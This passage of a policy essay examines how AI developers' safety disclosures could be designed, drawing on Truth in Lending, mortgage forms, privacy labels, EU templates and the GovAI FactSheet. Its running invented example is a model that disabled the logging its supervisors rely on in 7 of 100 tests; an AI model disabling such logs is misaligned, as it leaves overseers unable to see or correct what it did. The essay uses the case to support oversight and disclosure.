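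By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments includes publishing the auditors' findings.

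Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor might apply. The standards are "internal", so a company could write undemanding ones and receive a truthful report that it had met them. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's only stated job is to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a week of testing to a permanent office inside the company.

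That breadth reflects a problem with the field as well as the drafting. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing until companies make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Until then, the evidence behind an auditor's opinion is more useful to the public than the opinion alone.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. A reader told only that OpenAI has external auditors could not tell whether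 they have that access.

The White House is considering whether to make the voluntary accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. To judge an audit's scope under any of these schemes, readers would need at least the following.

| What to publish | What readers could learn from it |
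|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor, who can end the work, and any close ties between them | How much the auditor risks by criticising the company |
| The exact claim the auditor tested, and who wrote the standard | Whether "passed" means safe, or only consistent with the company's own rules |
| The models and versions covered, including those in use only inside the company | Whether the most dangerous model was in scope |
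| The access the auditor asked for, received and was refused | Whether the auditor could have found a problem |
| The counts behind each average | Whether pooling hides a bad result |
| Who could edit the text, what they removed, and whether it was good or bad news | How far to discount the public version |

Disclosing an audit's limits need not take much space. METR covered the payment terms, editing rights, access and excluded questions for Opus 5.5 in a few short paragraphs at the start of its summary. A company worried that listing refused requests would reveal secrets could usually name the type of material it withheld without describing its contents.

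Most of these terms are settled before the auditor begins, so companies could publish them when they sign the contract. If each of the six did so by 31 December, the public would know which audits to expect and which questions each auditor should answer. If a company later dropped an audit, or narrowed it after an unwelcome early result, the public could see the change. New York's job applicants have no such list, and can't tell whether an employer hid a bad audit or never needed one.

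## Standard formats and the record of Truth in Lending

Most ways of obeying a disclosure law without informing anyone depend on choices that the law leaves to the company. A *standard format* removes some of those choices. It is a template that fixes which items appear, in what order, and how to define or calculate each one. For example, a regulator could make every developer begin its system card with a table of tests for loss of control. The invented company that put its result on page 171 would then have to publish this row near the front:

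| Behaviour | Safeguards | Tasks | Failures | Company's limit | Previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the logging that supervisors rely on | Off | 100 | 7 | 10 | None |

The company could no longer keep the limit on a different web page, write "within limits" instead of the 7, or later raise the limit without showing the old one. But it would still choose the hundred tasks, the software the model worked through, and the limit itself. It could also split one limit into thirty, much as Persson's landlord splits the rent. The row helps only if the figures are true and the regulator picked the right columns.

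American lenders have had to state the cost of credit in a prescribed way since 1968, so researchers have had time to find out how much a standard format achieves.

### The annual percentage rate

Before 1968, lenders typically advertised low monthly payments without mentioning interest, or quoted a rate about half the true one, according to *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007). Suppose a shop sells $1,000 of furniture on credit, and the buyer pays $100 a month for a year. The interest comes to $200, so the shop could advertise a rate of 20 per cent. But the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, and less than $100 by the last. Calculated on the balance owed each month, the annual rate is 35 per cent.

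The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 made lenders disclose this second figure, the *annual percentage rate* (APR). Paul Douglas, the senator behind the law, recalled that lenders met the idea with "a storm of indignation and protest". Shops and car dealers that provided their own credit objected most.

The APR also includes many fees. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 for a year at 10 per cent interest and repays $1,100 at the end. The lender keeps $40 of the loan as an arrangement fee, so the borrower receives only $960 and pays $140 for the use of it:

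140 ÷ 960 = 14.6%.

A second lender that charges 12 per cent and no fee has a higher interest rate, but its loan is cheaper. A borrower will see this at once by comparing the APRs, which are 14.6 per cent for the first loan and 12 per cent for the second.

Once the law had fixed the APR calculation, lenders had a reason to move charges outside it. The APR leaves out premiums for credit insurance if the lender discloses that the insurance is optional and the borrower signs up for it. On mortgages, it also leaves out reasonable charges for appraisals and title insurance. If the first lender replaced its $40 fee with a $40 premium for optional insurance, the APR would fall to 10 per cent, and the borrower would still receive $960. The insurance may be worth having, but a borrower who compared only APRs would now prefer this lender. Pricewatch's shops similarly made their money on faster delivery,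 which the ranking left out.

### Weaker enforcement after 1981

Borrowers and their advocates filed more than 17,000 federal lawsuits under the act between 1969 and 1980. Lenders complained that they couldn't tell what counted as compliance, and Congress passed a simpler version that took effect in April 1981. It limited penalties to significant violations and made it easier for lenders to avoid them by correcting their mistakes. This changed little for banks, because federal supervisors kept examining them regularly. Finance companies, which lend but don't take deposits, weren't examined this way, so lawsuits had been the main threat to those that broke the rules.

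Stango and Zinman used this difference to test whether disclosure protects people who misjudge interest. They measured misjudgment using a 1983 national survey, which asked people to imagine paying for $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments. People estimated the total they would repay, and then the interest rate it implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 should have answered 35 per cent. More than 98 per cent gave a rate too low for their own estimate, and about a fifth made the same mistake as the furniture shop's advertisement.

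The economists sorted households into five groups by the size of this error and compared the interest rates on 3,094 of their real loans, many of them for cars. Because some households had several loans, the economists could compare what the same household paid to different kinds of lender, before and after the reform. At finance companies after the reform, households that were worse at judging interest paid rates roughly 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the most accurate group. They did not pay significantly more at banks, or at finance companies before the reform. On a typical car loan, the extra interest meant borrowing 6 to 8 per cent less for the same monthly payment.

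Some of the individual estimates are imprecise, and the survey measured people's errors only once. People who misjudge interest may also be riskier borrowers, but that alone wouldn't explain why they began to pay more at one kind of lender after 1981. More likely, finance companies had less to fear from hiding the rate. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began checking advertisements for car loans in 1985, it found thousands of finance companies breaking the rules.

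Banks and finance companies were subject to the same disclosure rules throughout, so the format alone did not protect these borrowers. *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2011), the published version of the study, also found that the cost of complying with the act appeared to raise interest rates overall. The net effect on what borrowers paid is therefore ambiguous, though weak enforcement clearly widened the gap between borrowers who misjudged interest and those who didn't.

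By then, policymakers were also relying on disclosure more than Congress had planned. According to *The Long History of Truth in Lending*, lawmakers had for decades combined disclosure rules with limits on what lenders could charge. Those limits eroded in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and policymakers came to treat disclosure as a substitute only after the 1968 act had passed. California's SB 53 has relied on disclosure without such limits from the start, since it makes developers disclose their danger thresholds but doesn't set any.

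### Testing the mortgage forms

A second law, passed in 1974, gave mortgage borrowers an estimate of their closing costs on a separate form. Applicants then received two forms at the start and two more shortly before closing, and the forms used different terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting Mortgage Loan Disclosures Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the Federal Reserve Board and the housing department later considered merging the forms but concluded that Congress would have to change the law.

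Lacko and Pappalardo (2008) told a workshop, in *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, that the FTC's cases against deceptive lenders had meanwhile shown that the existing forms did not prevent deception. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), the two economists had already tested whether better forms were possible. They gave 819 recent mortgage customers the papers for two imaginary loans. Half received the existing forms, and half a three-page prototype with all the main costs on its first page. People answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80 per cent with the prototype. The table shows some of the questions.

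| What people had to find or explain | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Why the interest rate and the APR can differ | 79% | 59% |
| Whether the loan included optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| The amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final "balloon" payment | 30% | 30% |

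The existing forms in the test gave a fuller estimate of closing costs than the law required, as many lenders' forms did, so borrowers who received only the legal minimum would probably have done worse. Even with these forms, half of the borrowers couldn't find the loan amount, perhaps because the law also required a figure called the "amount financed", which is usually smaller. The prototype did better because Lacko and Pappalardo ignored the legal list of items and asked what a borrower most needed to know. They left out the confusing figures and added totals the law had never required. Still, 30 per cent of people missed the balloon payment, which the prototype highlighted.

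The prototype raised the average score by 22 points for complicated loans and by 16 for simple ones. It helped borrowers with good and bad credit about equally. This is encouraging for AI disclosures, because it suggests that a clear format can help even when the subject is difficult.

In 2010 Congress ordered the forms merged and gave the job to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau put its drafts through ten rounds of small tests before paying for a large one. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes the large test, in which 858 people in 20 places answered questions about either the old or the new forms. Those given the old forms got 59.3 per cent right, and those given the new ones got 76.2 per cent. Both experienced and inexperienced borrowers did better with the new forms, on easy and difficult loans alike.

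Some facts remained hard to find with the new forms. Only 43 per cent of people using them could identify the highest monthly payment of principal and interest, up from 14.5 per cent with the old forms. On one question about closing costs, the share of correct answers fell from 86.2 per cent with the old forms to 46.3 per cent with the new ones. The bureau studied the wrong answers, changed the design, and tried the new version on another small group before issuing its rule. Without the large test, it would have put the same confusing item in front of nearly every mortgage borrower in the country. Because every company uses the regulator's template, a bad one misleads far more people than a single company's bad disclosure.

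Both tests took place in quiet rooms with people who had agreed to read the forms. The new forms took effect in October 2015, and the CFPB reviewed the results in *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020). Borrowers who took out mortgages after the change were more likely to call their forms easy to understand, but loan officers thought that customers found them harder. More borrowers applied to several lenders than before, although most still applied to only one, and fewer shopped around for a closing agent. These findings don't prove that the forms caused the changes. Lenders typically estimated that introducing the forms cost $146 for each mortgage they made in 2015, or about 2 per cent of the average cost of making one.

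Truth in Lending also covers credit cards, whose disclosures confuse many readers too. Public Citizen's *American Banker* op-ed describes a survey that tested people on card disclosures they read on smartphones and other computers. More than half scored below 65 per cent.

### Better understanding and better choices

People who understand a disclosure may still make the same choice they would have made without it. American mutual funds used to send investors a full prospectus, sometimes hundreds of pages long. In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed letting funds instead send a summary of two to four pages, with the objectives, fees, risks and past returns under standard headings. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the summary format on 186 members of Harvard's non-academic staff.

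Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. Some received only the full prospectuses, some only the summaries, and some the summaries with the option to request the full prospectuses, which few did. The economists later paid each person 0.1 per cent of the value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100.

People given summaries finished in an average of 22.5 minutes instead of 31.2, according to the FINRA Foundation's *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals Mutual Fund Choices*, but they chose funds with about the same fees and past returns as everyone else. Half of the participants were investing for only a month, so they should have avoided funds with large one-off sales charges. Whichever documents they had, they chose portfolios with charges about 2 percentage points above the lowest available. To justify this,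 they would have had to expect their funds to outperform the cheapest ones by an annual rate of 24 percentage points.

The mistake cost each of them only about $2, so they had little reason to think hard. Still, they read for more than 20 minutes, which suggests that many didn't realise how much a one-off charge matters over a short period. A shorter document shows people the charge but doesn't teach them to divide it by the length of the investment.

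An AI customer could make a similar mistake with the row about disabled logging. Seven failures in 100 tasks may look reassuring beside a limit of 10, and the customer may not work out how many failures that would mean in a busy office. The template would need to show the customer what the rate means in use. A regulator who already knows what to do with the figure would benefit just from finding it sooner.

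### Privacy labels and false entries

Privacy researchers have borrowed the idea of the nutrition label. In 2010 Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in which 764 people answered online questions about companies' privacy practices. Each person used one of five formats: a standard table, a shorter table, a short standard text, an ordinary privacy policy, or a "layered" policy with a summary on top. People found information faster and more accurately with the standard formats. Each company wrote its own summary for the layered policy, so readers had to learn a new arrangement every time.

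Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and Apple tells users that it hasn't verified them. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford examined 1,759 iPhone apps and published the results in 2022. About a fifth of the apps were labeled as collecting no data. Roughly four in five of those contained software from a tracking company, and more than two thirds contacted a known tracking service as soon as someone opened them.

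Some of these developers may have lied, but many probably didn't know what their apps did. Another team at Carnegie Mellon watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels and found that they misunderstood Apple's definitions and overlooked data that other companies' code collected. Whatever the cause, a false label left users worse informed than a long policy they didn't read, because they could quickly read the label and be misled.

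Kollnig's team could catch the false labels because anyone can install an app and watch what data it sends. Nobody outside an AI company can repeat its count of failures on an unreleased model, so a clear template for AI disclosures needs an auditor or regulator with access to the test records even more than app labels do.

### Templates for AI developers

The European Commission's template for training data is the most detailed public disclosure format that the law now requires AI developers to use. It replaces phrases such as "the public internet" with a list of the website domains that supplied the most material. Large companies must list the top 10 per cent of domains, ranked by the amount of content collected, and smaller companies can list fewer. An illustrator can therefore check whether the list includes the site that hosts her drawings, although she still can't search for individual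 drawings.

The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, for under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A developer with 15 trillion tokens would have to tick the last box and couldn't write "billions". But the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, and developers at either end of it tick the same box.

The template is weaker on data that developers buy. They have to disclose whether they have licensing deals and for which types of content, but not with whom. A company with an embarrassing source therefore has some reason to license the data instead of collecting it from a website. The list of domains could also be very long, although software can search a list much more easily than it can interpret a vague paragraph. How well the template works in practice is still unclear, because none of the leading developers that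 Blankvoort and colleagues checked had published a summary by March 2026.

Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice also fill in a Model Documentation Form for officials and for businesses that build on the model. It asks for facts such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. Each item is marked with the audience entitled to it. For the number of parameters, officials get a figure to two significant digits, while other businesses get a range. Requiring a figure prevents a developer from telling officials only that the model is "large". The public doesn't receive the form, and safety test results go in a separate report with a much freer format.

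Researchers designed STREAM, a voluntary standard published in 2025, for reporting the results of tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It includes a three-page template. For each test, the developer should explain what danger the test measures, which version of the model it tested and with what tools, how people or other models performed, and what result would have led to a different conclusion. These details would expose most of the ways a company could mislead readers with a single score, such as testing a model with safeguards on and presenting the result as its raw ability.

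STREAM leaves the choice of tests to the developer, however, who could follow the standard perfectly for three easy tests and leave out a fourth that went badly. The standard also makes reports longer, because every test needs a page or so of explanation. A specialist would welcome those pages, but a journalist on release day would need the one-row version as well.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has proposed something much shorter. It invests in AI startups, so it has a financial interest in keeping their legal duties light. Perault's *AI Model Facts* suggests that the developer of a base model could publish a brief sheet with six items: the model's training data cutoff, its release date, the languages it supports, where the company is headquartered, links to the terms of service, and scores on well-established benchmarks. The developer would update the sheet with each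 new model and whenever it knew that an important item had changed. Startups that adapt someone else's model would be exempt.

Length and vague wording would hardly be a problem with such a sheet, because items like a release date are hard to obscure. But five of the six items have nothing to do with danger. For the sixth, benchmark scores, developers could choose the tests on which they do best unless the law names the tests. Perault also wants the law to leave some flexibility in the format. The invented company could fill in all six items accurately without mentioning its disabled logs.

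Perault leaves out risk partly for constitutional reasons. American courts more readily accept a duty to disclose commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", and a federal appeals court has blocked California laws that made internet companies assess risks to children or explain their policies on contested speech. Perault argues that a duty to predict a model's future dangers would fail for the same reason.

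This argument is stronger against requiring opinions than against requiring counts. "Our model poses a low risk of catastrophe" is an opinion, while "the model disabled its logging in 7 of 100 tasks" reports something that has already happened. A company could still argue in court that the choice of test is controversial. But a template of counts, dates and limits would be easier to defend than one that required an essay on risk, and harder to fill with vague language.

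### The GovAI FactSheet

One AI disclosure template, the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, has been in use long enough for researchers to study the answers. The coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks companies that want to sell AI systems to its members to answer the sheet's 23 questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

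The FactSheet fixes the topics and their order, but companies answer in open text boxes. They answered best when the answer helped to sell the product. Sixteen of the 39 sheets got the top score for describing what the system is for and where it works, while 22 got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way to measure performance. One company claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the performance question by stating how much time its product saved in writing reports.

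The scores depend on two researchers' judgment of what counts as informative, but anyone could check that more than half of the sheets contained no performance figure. The coalition reviews the sheets mainly for completeness, so a company can pass by writing something in every box.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the thin answers. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, and some companies treat them as advertisements. One seller worried that competitors could use a public-records request to obtain anything it wrote for a public body. Others had built their products on a model from a company such as OpenAI and had never been told what was in its training data, so they could not have answered the question fully.

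Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on tests, audits and other buyers' experience to judge quality. That suits a city official who can call the seller and ask what "90% accuracy" means, but it would help a member of the public much less. Some of the weakness also comes from this particular template, which is voluntary and doesn't define what a performance figure must include. A box that required the number of test cases, the number of errors and the source of the cases would be harder to fill with a slogan, although a company might then leave it blank. A blank box can still be useful if the template displays it, because people learn to distrust missing information more readily than complex information.

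### When the fields go out of date

Critics usually object that templates for AI will soon be obsolete, and the history of the mortgage forms supports this. The bureau started work on the combined forms in January 2011, and lenders began using them 57 months later. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 after about three months, so at that pace a company could release 19 models while a regulator designed one form. Lacko and Pappalardo's prototype covered only fixed-rate loans, and they expected loans with changing payments to need an extra page. Similarly, a template for chatbots might leave out what matters most about a team of agents that works unsupervised for a week.

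Outdated fields can mislead readers as well as waste space. If the law requires a test that every new model passes, perfect scores will reassure readers about a danger the test no longer measures.

But some parts of a template go out of date sooner than others. The APR has lasted for more than half a century because it is a method of calculation that lenders can apply to loans nobody had thought of in 1968. Most columns in the row about disabled logging also work for new tests. Whatever the test, a reader will want to know which safeguards were on, how many times the company ran it, how often the model failed, what the limit was and whether the company had changed it. The choice of tests goes out of date much faster, so a legislature could write the columns into law and let a regulator revise the list of tests every few months.

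Changing the tests makes it harder to compare models over time, because a better score could come from a safer model or an easier test. Developers could address this by running both the old and new tests on the same model whenever the list changes. This would take some extra work, but without it, each revision could hide a rise in a company's failures.

A regulator will still miss some dangers that the developer has noticed. An open box for "other risks" would probably attract the kind of answers the FactSheet did. A stricter rule would require a row, with the same columns, for any other test result that executives considered when approving the release. Some companies might respond by showing their executives fewer results, but those executives would then be approving releases with less information than the company had, and an auditor with access to the test records could discover this.

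## Requiring the important finding to be prominent

A template can specify every column of the row about disabled logging and still let the company choose where and when to show it. The company could print the row on page 1 or page 171, in large type or in a footnote. It could show the row to customers before they sign a contract or put it in a manual they get afterwards. These decisions affect how many people notice the figures. A *salience requirement* limits these choices by making a company show a given fact prominently, at a set place or time.

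### Taxes and fees that buyers overlook

The best evidence that prominence matters comes from research on price tags. Most American shops leave sales tax off the tag and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft report an experiment at a Californian supermarket where the tax was 7.375 per cent. For three weeks in 2006, they put a second tag under the ordinary one for about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories. It showed the price with tax, so a $5.00 deodorant was also marked $5.37.

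Sales of those products fell by about 8 per cent relative to untagged products in the same aisle and toiletries in two other shops. The economists estimated that raising the shelf price by the amount of the tax would have cut sales by about 12 per cent, so before the tags, shoppers had been reacting to the tax only about a third as strongly as to an equal price rise. Most knew about the tax, since the median shopper in a survey correctly said whether seven out of eight products were taxable, but they weren't thinking about it when they looked at the shelf.

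Hundreds of new tags might have put shoppers off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also studied beer sales from 1970 to 2003. American states tax beer twice, with one tax included in the shelf price and another added at the till. People drank 0.87 per cent less beer when the shelf-price tax raised the price by 1 per cent, but only 0.20 per cent less when the tax at the till raised it by the same amount.

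Timing can matter as much as placement. In August 2015 the ticket resale site StubHub showed half of its American visitors the full price from the start. The other half saw the fees, about 15 per cent of the ticket price, only at checkout. Everyone saw the full price before paying. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) found in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that people who saw the fees late spent almost 21 per cent more, were 14 per cent more likely to buy a ticket, and bought better seats. Many gave up at checkout, but the larger number who reached it more than made up for this. Even among people who had visited the site at least ten times before, those who saw the fees late spent 15 per cent more.

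Revealing a fee late doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of a large German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started to buy, but more also dropped out, and sales ended up about the same. How much a buyer loses by turning back may explain part of the difference. A business that has spent three months building a product on an AI model would lose much more than someone buying a ticket, so a warning that reaches it only then will probably change little.

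### The credit card notice

Prominent disclosure had much less effect under the American credit card law of 2009. The law made banks show on each monthly statement how long the debt would last and what it would cost if the customer made only minimum payments, alongside the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. The share of customers paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points from 5.3 per cent. The notice saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest.

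The same law limited fees. For example, banks could no longer charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to such fees in advance. These limits saved customers an estimated $11.9 billion a year, about 200 times as much as the notice saved them. The economists found no sign that banks raised interest rates to make up for the lost fees, although they couldn't rule out an increase that made up for part of the loss.

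The comparison is a little unfair because the notice could help only people who read it and had money to spare, whereas the fee limits helped everyone who would have paid the fees. Agarwal and colleagues mention that many banks put the notice only in the full statement, which online customers had to open as a PDF. Some customers probably never saw the notice, even though it was prominent on the page. A warning on the first page of a system card could easily have the same problem.

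### Privacy notices and unfamiliar risks

Prominence may do even less for a risk that people don't already understand. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) reports on an online survey about risky sexual behaviour in which different respondents saw different privacy notices. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the six versions of the notice ranged from one that used all the recommended techniques, such as clear titles and concrete examples, to one that used none. A control group saw a blank screen. The clearest version stated outright that the researchers would sell respondents' data and give it to insurance companies.

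The recommended techniques had little or no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. The study's results were no more encouraging for a bolder proposal, a warning box that lists only the terms people would least expect. Chilton told a conference that people were "very pleased" with the policy, and that those who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too.

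Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that disclosure mandates fail. To make the result harder to dismiss, the two professors circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data. Still, people answering a survey for a supposed medical project may not have believed that anyone would sell their answers. Other evidence is less bleak. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) rates the evidence for summary tables, shorter terms and simpler language as mixed. It reports little or no support for summaries that readers must click to expand.

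The University of Chicago Law School also describes an experiment in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 people either vague or explicit accounts of practices such as Google's scanning of email. The explicit wording made no measurable difference. Many people in both groups found the practices highly intrusive but believed they had agreed to them. They seem to have relied on what they already assumed companies were allowed to do.

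A shopper who notices an extra 37 cents knows what it means, will have to pay it, and can put the deodorant back. Someone who learns that an insurer may buy their survey answers has to guess whether it will and what would happen if it did. The disabled logging is even harder to interpret. Most readers don't know what the logs are for or whether seven failures in 100 is a lot, and much of the harm might fall on strangers.

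The supermarket's tags were reminders of something shoppers already knew, but the findings in a system card are new to its readers. The company therefore needs to explain the consequence of a prominent finding and what the reader can do about it. It could write: "If the model disables its logs, you may not be able to find out what it did. Keep a separate log that it cannot reach."

### What "conspicuously" covers in SB 53

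The words "clearly and conspicuously" in California's SB 53 most naturally concern how easy a document is to find, not which finding comes first inside it. The state could argue that, because a developer may put its transparency report inside a system card, the required summaries must also be conspicuous within the card. But even if a court agreed, the invented company could comply with the requirement by publishing an easy-to-find summary that said results were "within limits".

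The law professor Lauren Willis writes in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* that American courts have often required little of disclosures that must be "clear and conspicuous." Some have taken the phrase to mean little more than visible. Others have accepted capital letters or a particular type size without evidence that more people read the text, although passages in capitals are harder to read. The FTC set a higher standard in its guide for online advertisers, where the "ultimate test" is whether the information actually reaches consumers. California's Attorney General could urge a court to read SB 53 that way, but a legislature that wants a particular finding to come first would do better to require it in the statute.

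### A sample first-page rule

Such a rule might require the first page of every system card, and the announcement of the model's release, to state:

- the three most serious findings that the developer has not resolved;
- any threshold in its safety framework that the model has crossed;
- any planned safety test that the developer did not run.

The rule covers the announcement because many people read only that, and Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 left out some of the bad news in the card. But the hypothetical company could follow all three parts of the rule without mentioning its logs.

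| Required item | A truthful but useless answer | Why the company can give it | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most serious unresolved findings | "The model may be out of date, may be weaker in some languages, and could be misused" | It treats the logging problem as resolved, because 7 is below its limit of 10 | The worst result for each danger on an official list, with the number of trials and the limit, resolved or not |
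| Thresholds crossed | "None" | The model stayed within the limit | Also any result that used up more than half of the failures allowed, and any limit changed since the last model |
| Planned tests not run | "None" | It never planned the harder test | Any test on an official list, or run on the previous model, that the developer skipped this time |

The tighter wording would put the logging result on the first page, since it is the worst in its category and seven is more than half of ten. If the company raised its limit to 15, seven would be less than half, but the company would have to report the change. It could still design an easier test that the model failed only twice. Readers could not tell this from the first page, so a salience requirement depends on someone checking how the company chose its tests.

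### Deciding which finding comes first

The official list in the tighter rule would have to reflect somebody's view of what matters. A bank that must be able to reconstruct what its software did would worry about disabled logs. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash has more reason to worry about false medical advice, and a safety researcher may care most about how the company ran the test.

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups put accuracy and privacy first when using AI tools. But users gave more weight than the others to seeing the sources behind an answer, while policymakers gave more to independent audits and information about training data. People's needs also changed with the task. Asked to pick the three features they would find most useful,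 12 per cent of users included the system's limits for an everyday question, but 44 per cent did for a health question. The researchers recruited many of the policymakers through personal contacts, so the sample doesn't represent policymakers in general.

Only 29 per cent of the users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73 per cent of the builders and 68 per cent of the policymakers. A rule requiring important findings on the first page would therefore reach mostly professionals, and regulators should choose the findings with those readers in mind. A warning for ordinary users would do more good if it appeared inside the product, for example when someone asks about a rash.

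*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that in corporate reporting, information is *material* if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) The word "obscuring" would fit the invented report well, but a law using this test would have to name the main users. If it named officials responsible for catastrophic risk, the disabled logs would probably count as material even if most customers ignored them.

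A developer that chooses which three findings to report as its worst has a reason to choose mild ones. An outside assessor who has seen the test records could choose instead, or could add a fourth finding to the developer's three. Having the assessor add a fourth would let readers see whether it and the developer disagreed about what was serious.

Each group of readers will want its own concern on the first page, and so many warnings could make each one harder to notice. A speaker at an FTC workshop in 2016 warned that ineffective disclosures can "overwhelm, confuse, or even distract" consumers. Three findings for each of four audiences would make twelve, and the page would start to become as long as a report. A cap of three findings avoids this but makes a model with twelve serious problems look like a model with three. To show that there are more, the developer could label the list "3 of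 12" and link to the rest.

### Testing what readers understood

Willis would judge a disclosure by what people learn from it instead of prescribing its text. The idea comes from pollution law, where a regulator can limit a factory's emissions and let the owner decide how to meet the limit. Willis gives the example of a bank that charges overdraft fees. The law might require at least 80 per cent of customers who pay a fee to have known about it and its amount when they made the decision that triggered it. An auditor would survey a random sample of these customers. The bank would pay for the audit but couldn't choose the auditor. If the bank missed the target, it might have to give up some of the fees.

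The CFPB tested its template mortgage forms before companies used them. Willis wants to go further and keep testing each company's real customers, because marketing can make a good form ineffective.

American regulators already use similar tests in a few areas. A drug company that wants to sell a medicine without a prescription must show that buyers can tell whether it suits them. The Food and Drug Administration has rejected a drug that 24 per cent of people chose wrongly and accepted one with an error rate of 5 per cent. In 1973 the FTC ordered the maker of Hawaiian Punch, which had advertised the drink as if it were mostly juice, to educate the public. One way to comply was to get 67 per cent of fruit-drink consumers to know that the drink was less than 20 per cent juice, which took ten years. Willis points out that the company had little incentive to hurry. An AI developer, however, may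 replace a model within months.

A test for a system card would have to be quicker. Suppose an auditor recruits 400 people who choose AI models for their employers. Half get the system card and an hour to use it, and the other half get only the launch announcement. Everyone then marks each statement on a list as "true", "false", "not reported" or "don't know". For the invented company, the statements might include these.

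| Statement | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards off, the model disabled its logs in some tests | True | The reader missed the finding |
| The model exceeded the company's limit for disabling logs | False | The reader assumed that every bad result broke a limit |
| The outside auditor concluded that the model was safe | False | The reader took a check of the figures for a check of safety |
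| The model never disables its logs when safeguards are on | Not reported | The reader assumed something the company hadn't shown |

The mix of answers would catch people who mark every alarming statement as true. Willis recommends such control questions because a company might otherwise teach customers the right responses without teaching them what they mean. Readers also need a way to say they don't know, because guessing would inflate the score. If the only choices were true and false, and 60 per cent of readers knew the answer while the rest guessed at random, 80 per cent would get it right. The auditor should also allow for chance, since with 200 readers, a card that 80 per cent of buyers could understand might easily score anywhere from 75 to 85 per cent.

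Comparison with the group that saw only the announcement would show how much people had learned from the card itself. A high score alone doesn't prove that a document is clear. Willis cites a survey in which most Facebook users understood 21 of 25 terms affecting their privacy, although more than three quarters admitted they had never read the terms of service.

The correct answers should come from the company's test records, not from the card. Otherwise, a developer could never fail on a result it had left out. *Impacts of Privacy Nutrition Labels on Users’ Privacy Perceptions* (2026) used a similar check. In one survey, 855 people said what they thought a health app did with their data, saw its privacy label and answered again. The researchers compared the answers with tests of the apps.

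The auditor would still have to decide which facts readers should know, and Willis accepts that this choice is as hard for a test as for a disclosure rule. But if the auditor kept the statements secret until the card was published, the developer would have a reason to make the whole card clear, whereas under a first-page rule it would know which page to focus on.

Regulators may prefer to prescribe what is disclosed rather than test whether people understand it, because a prescribed disclosure is easier to enforce. American law requires the managers of company pension plans to give members enough information to make informed decisions. According to Willis, the Department of Labor could have tested whether members were informed. Instead, it prescribed a set of disclosures and treated managers who supplied them as having complied.

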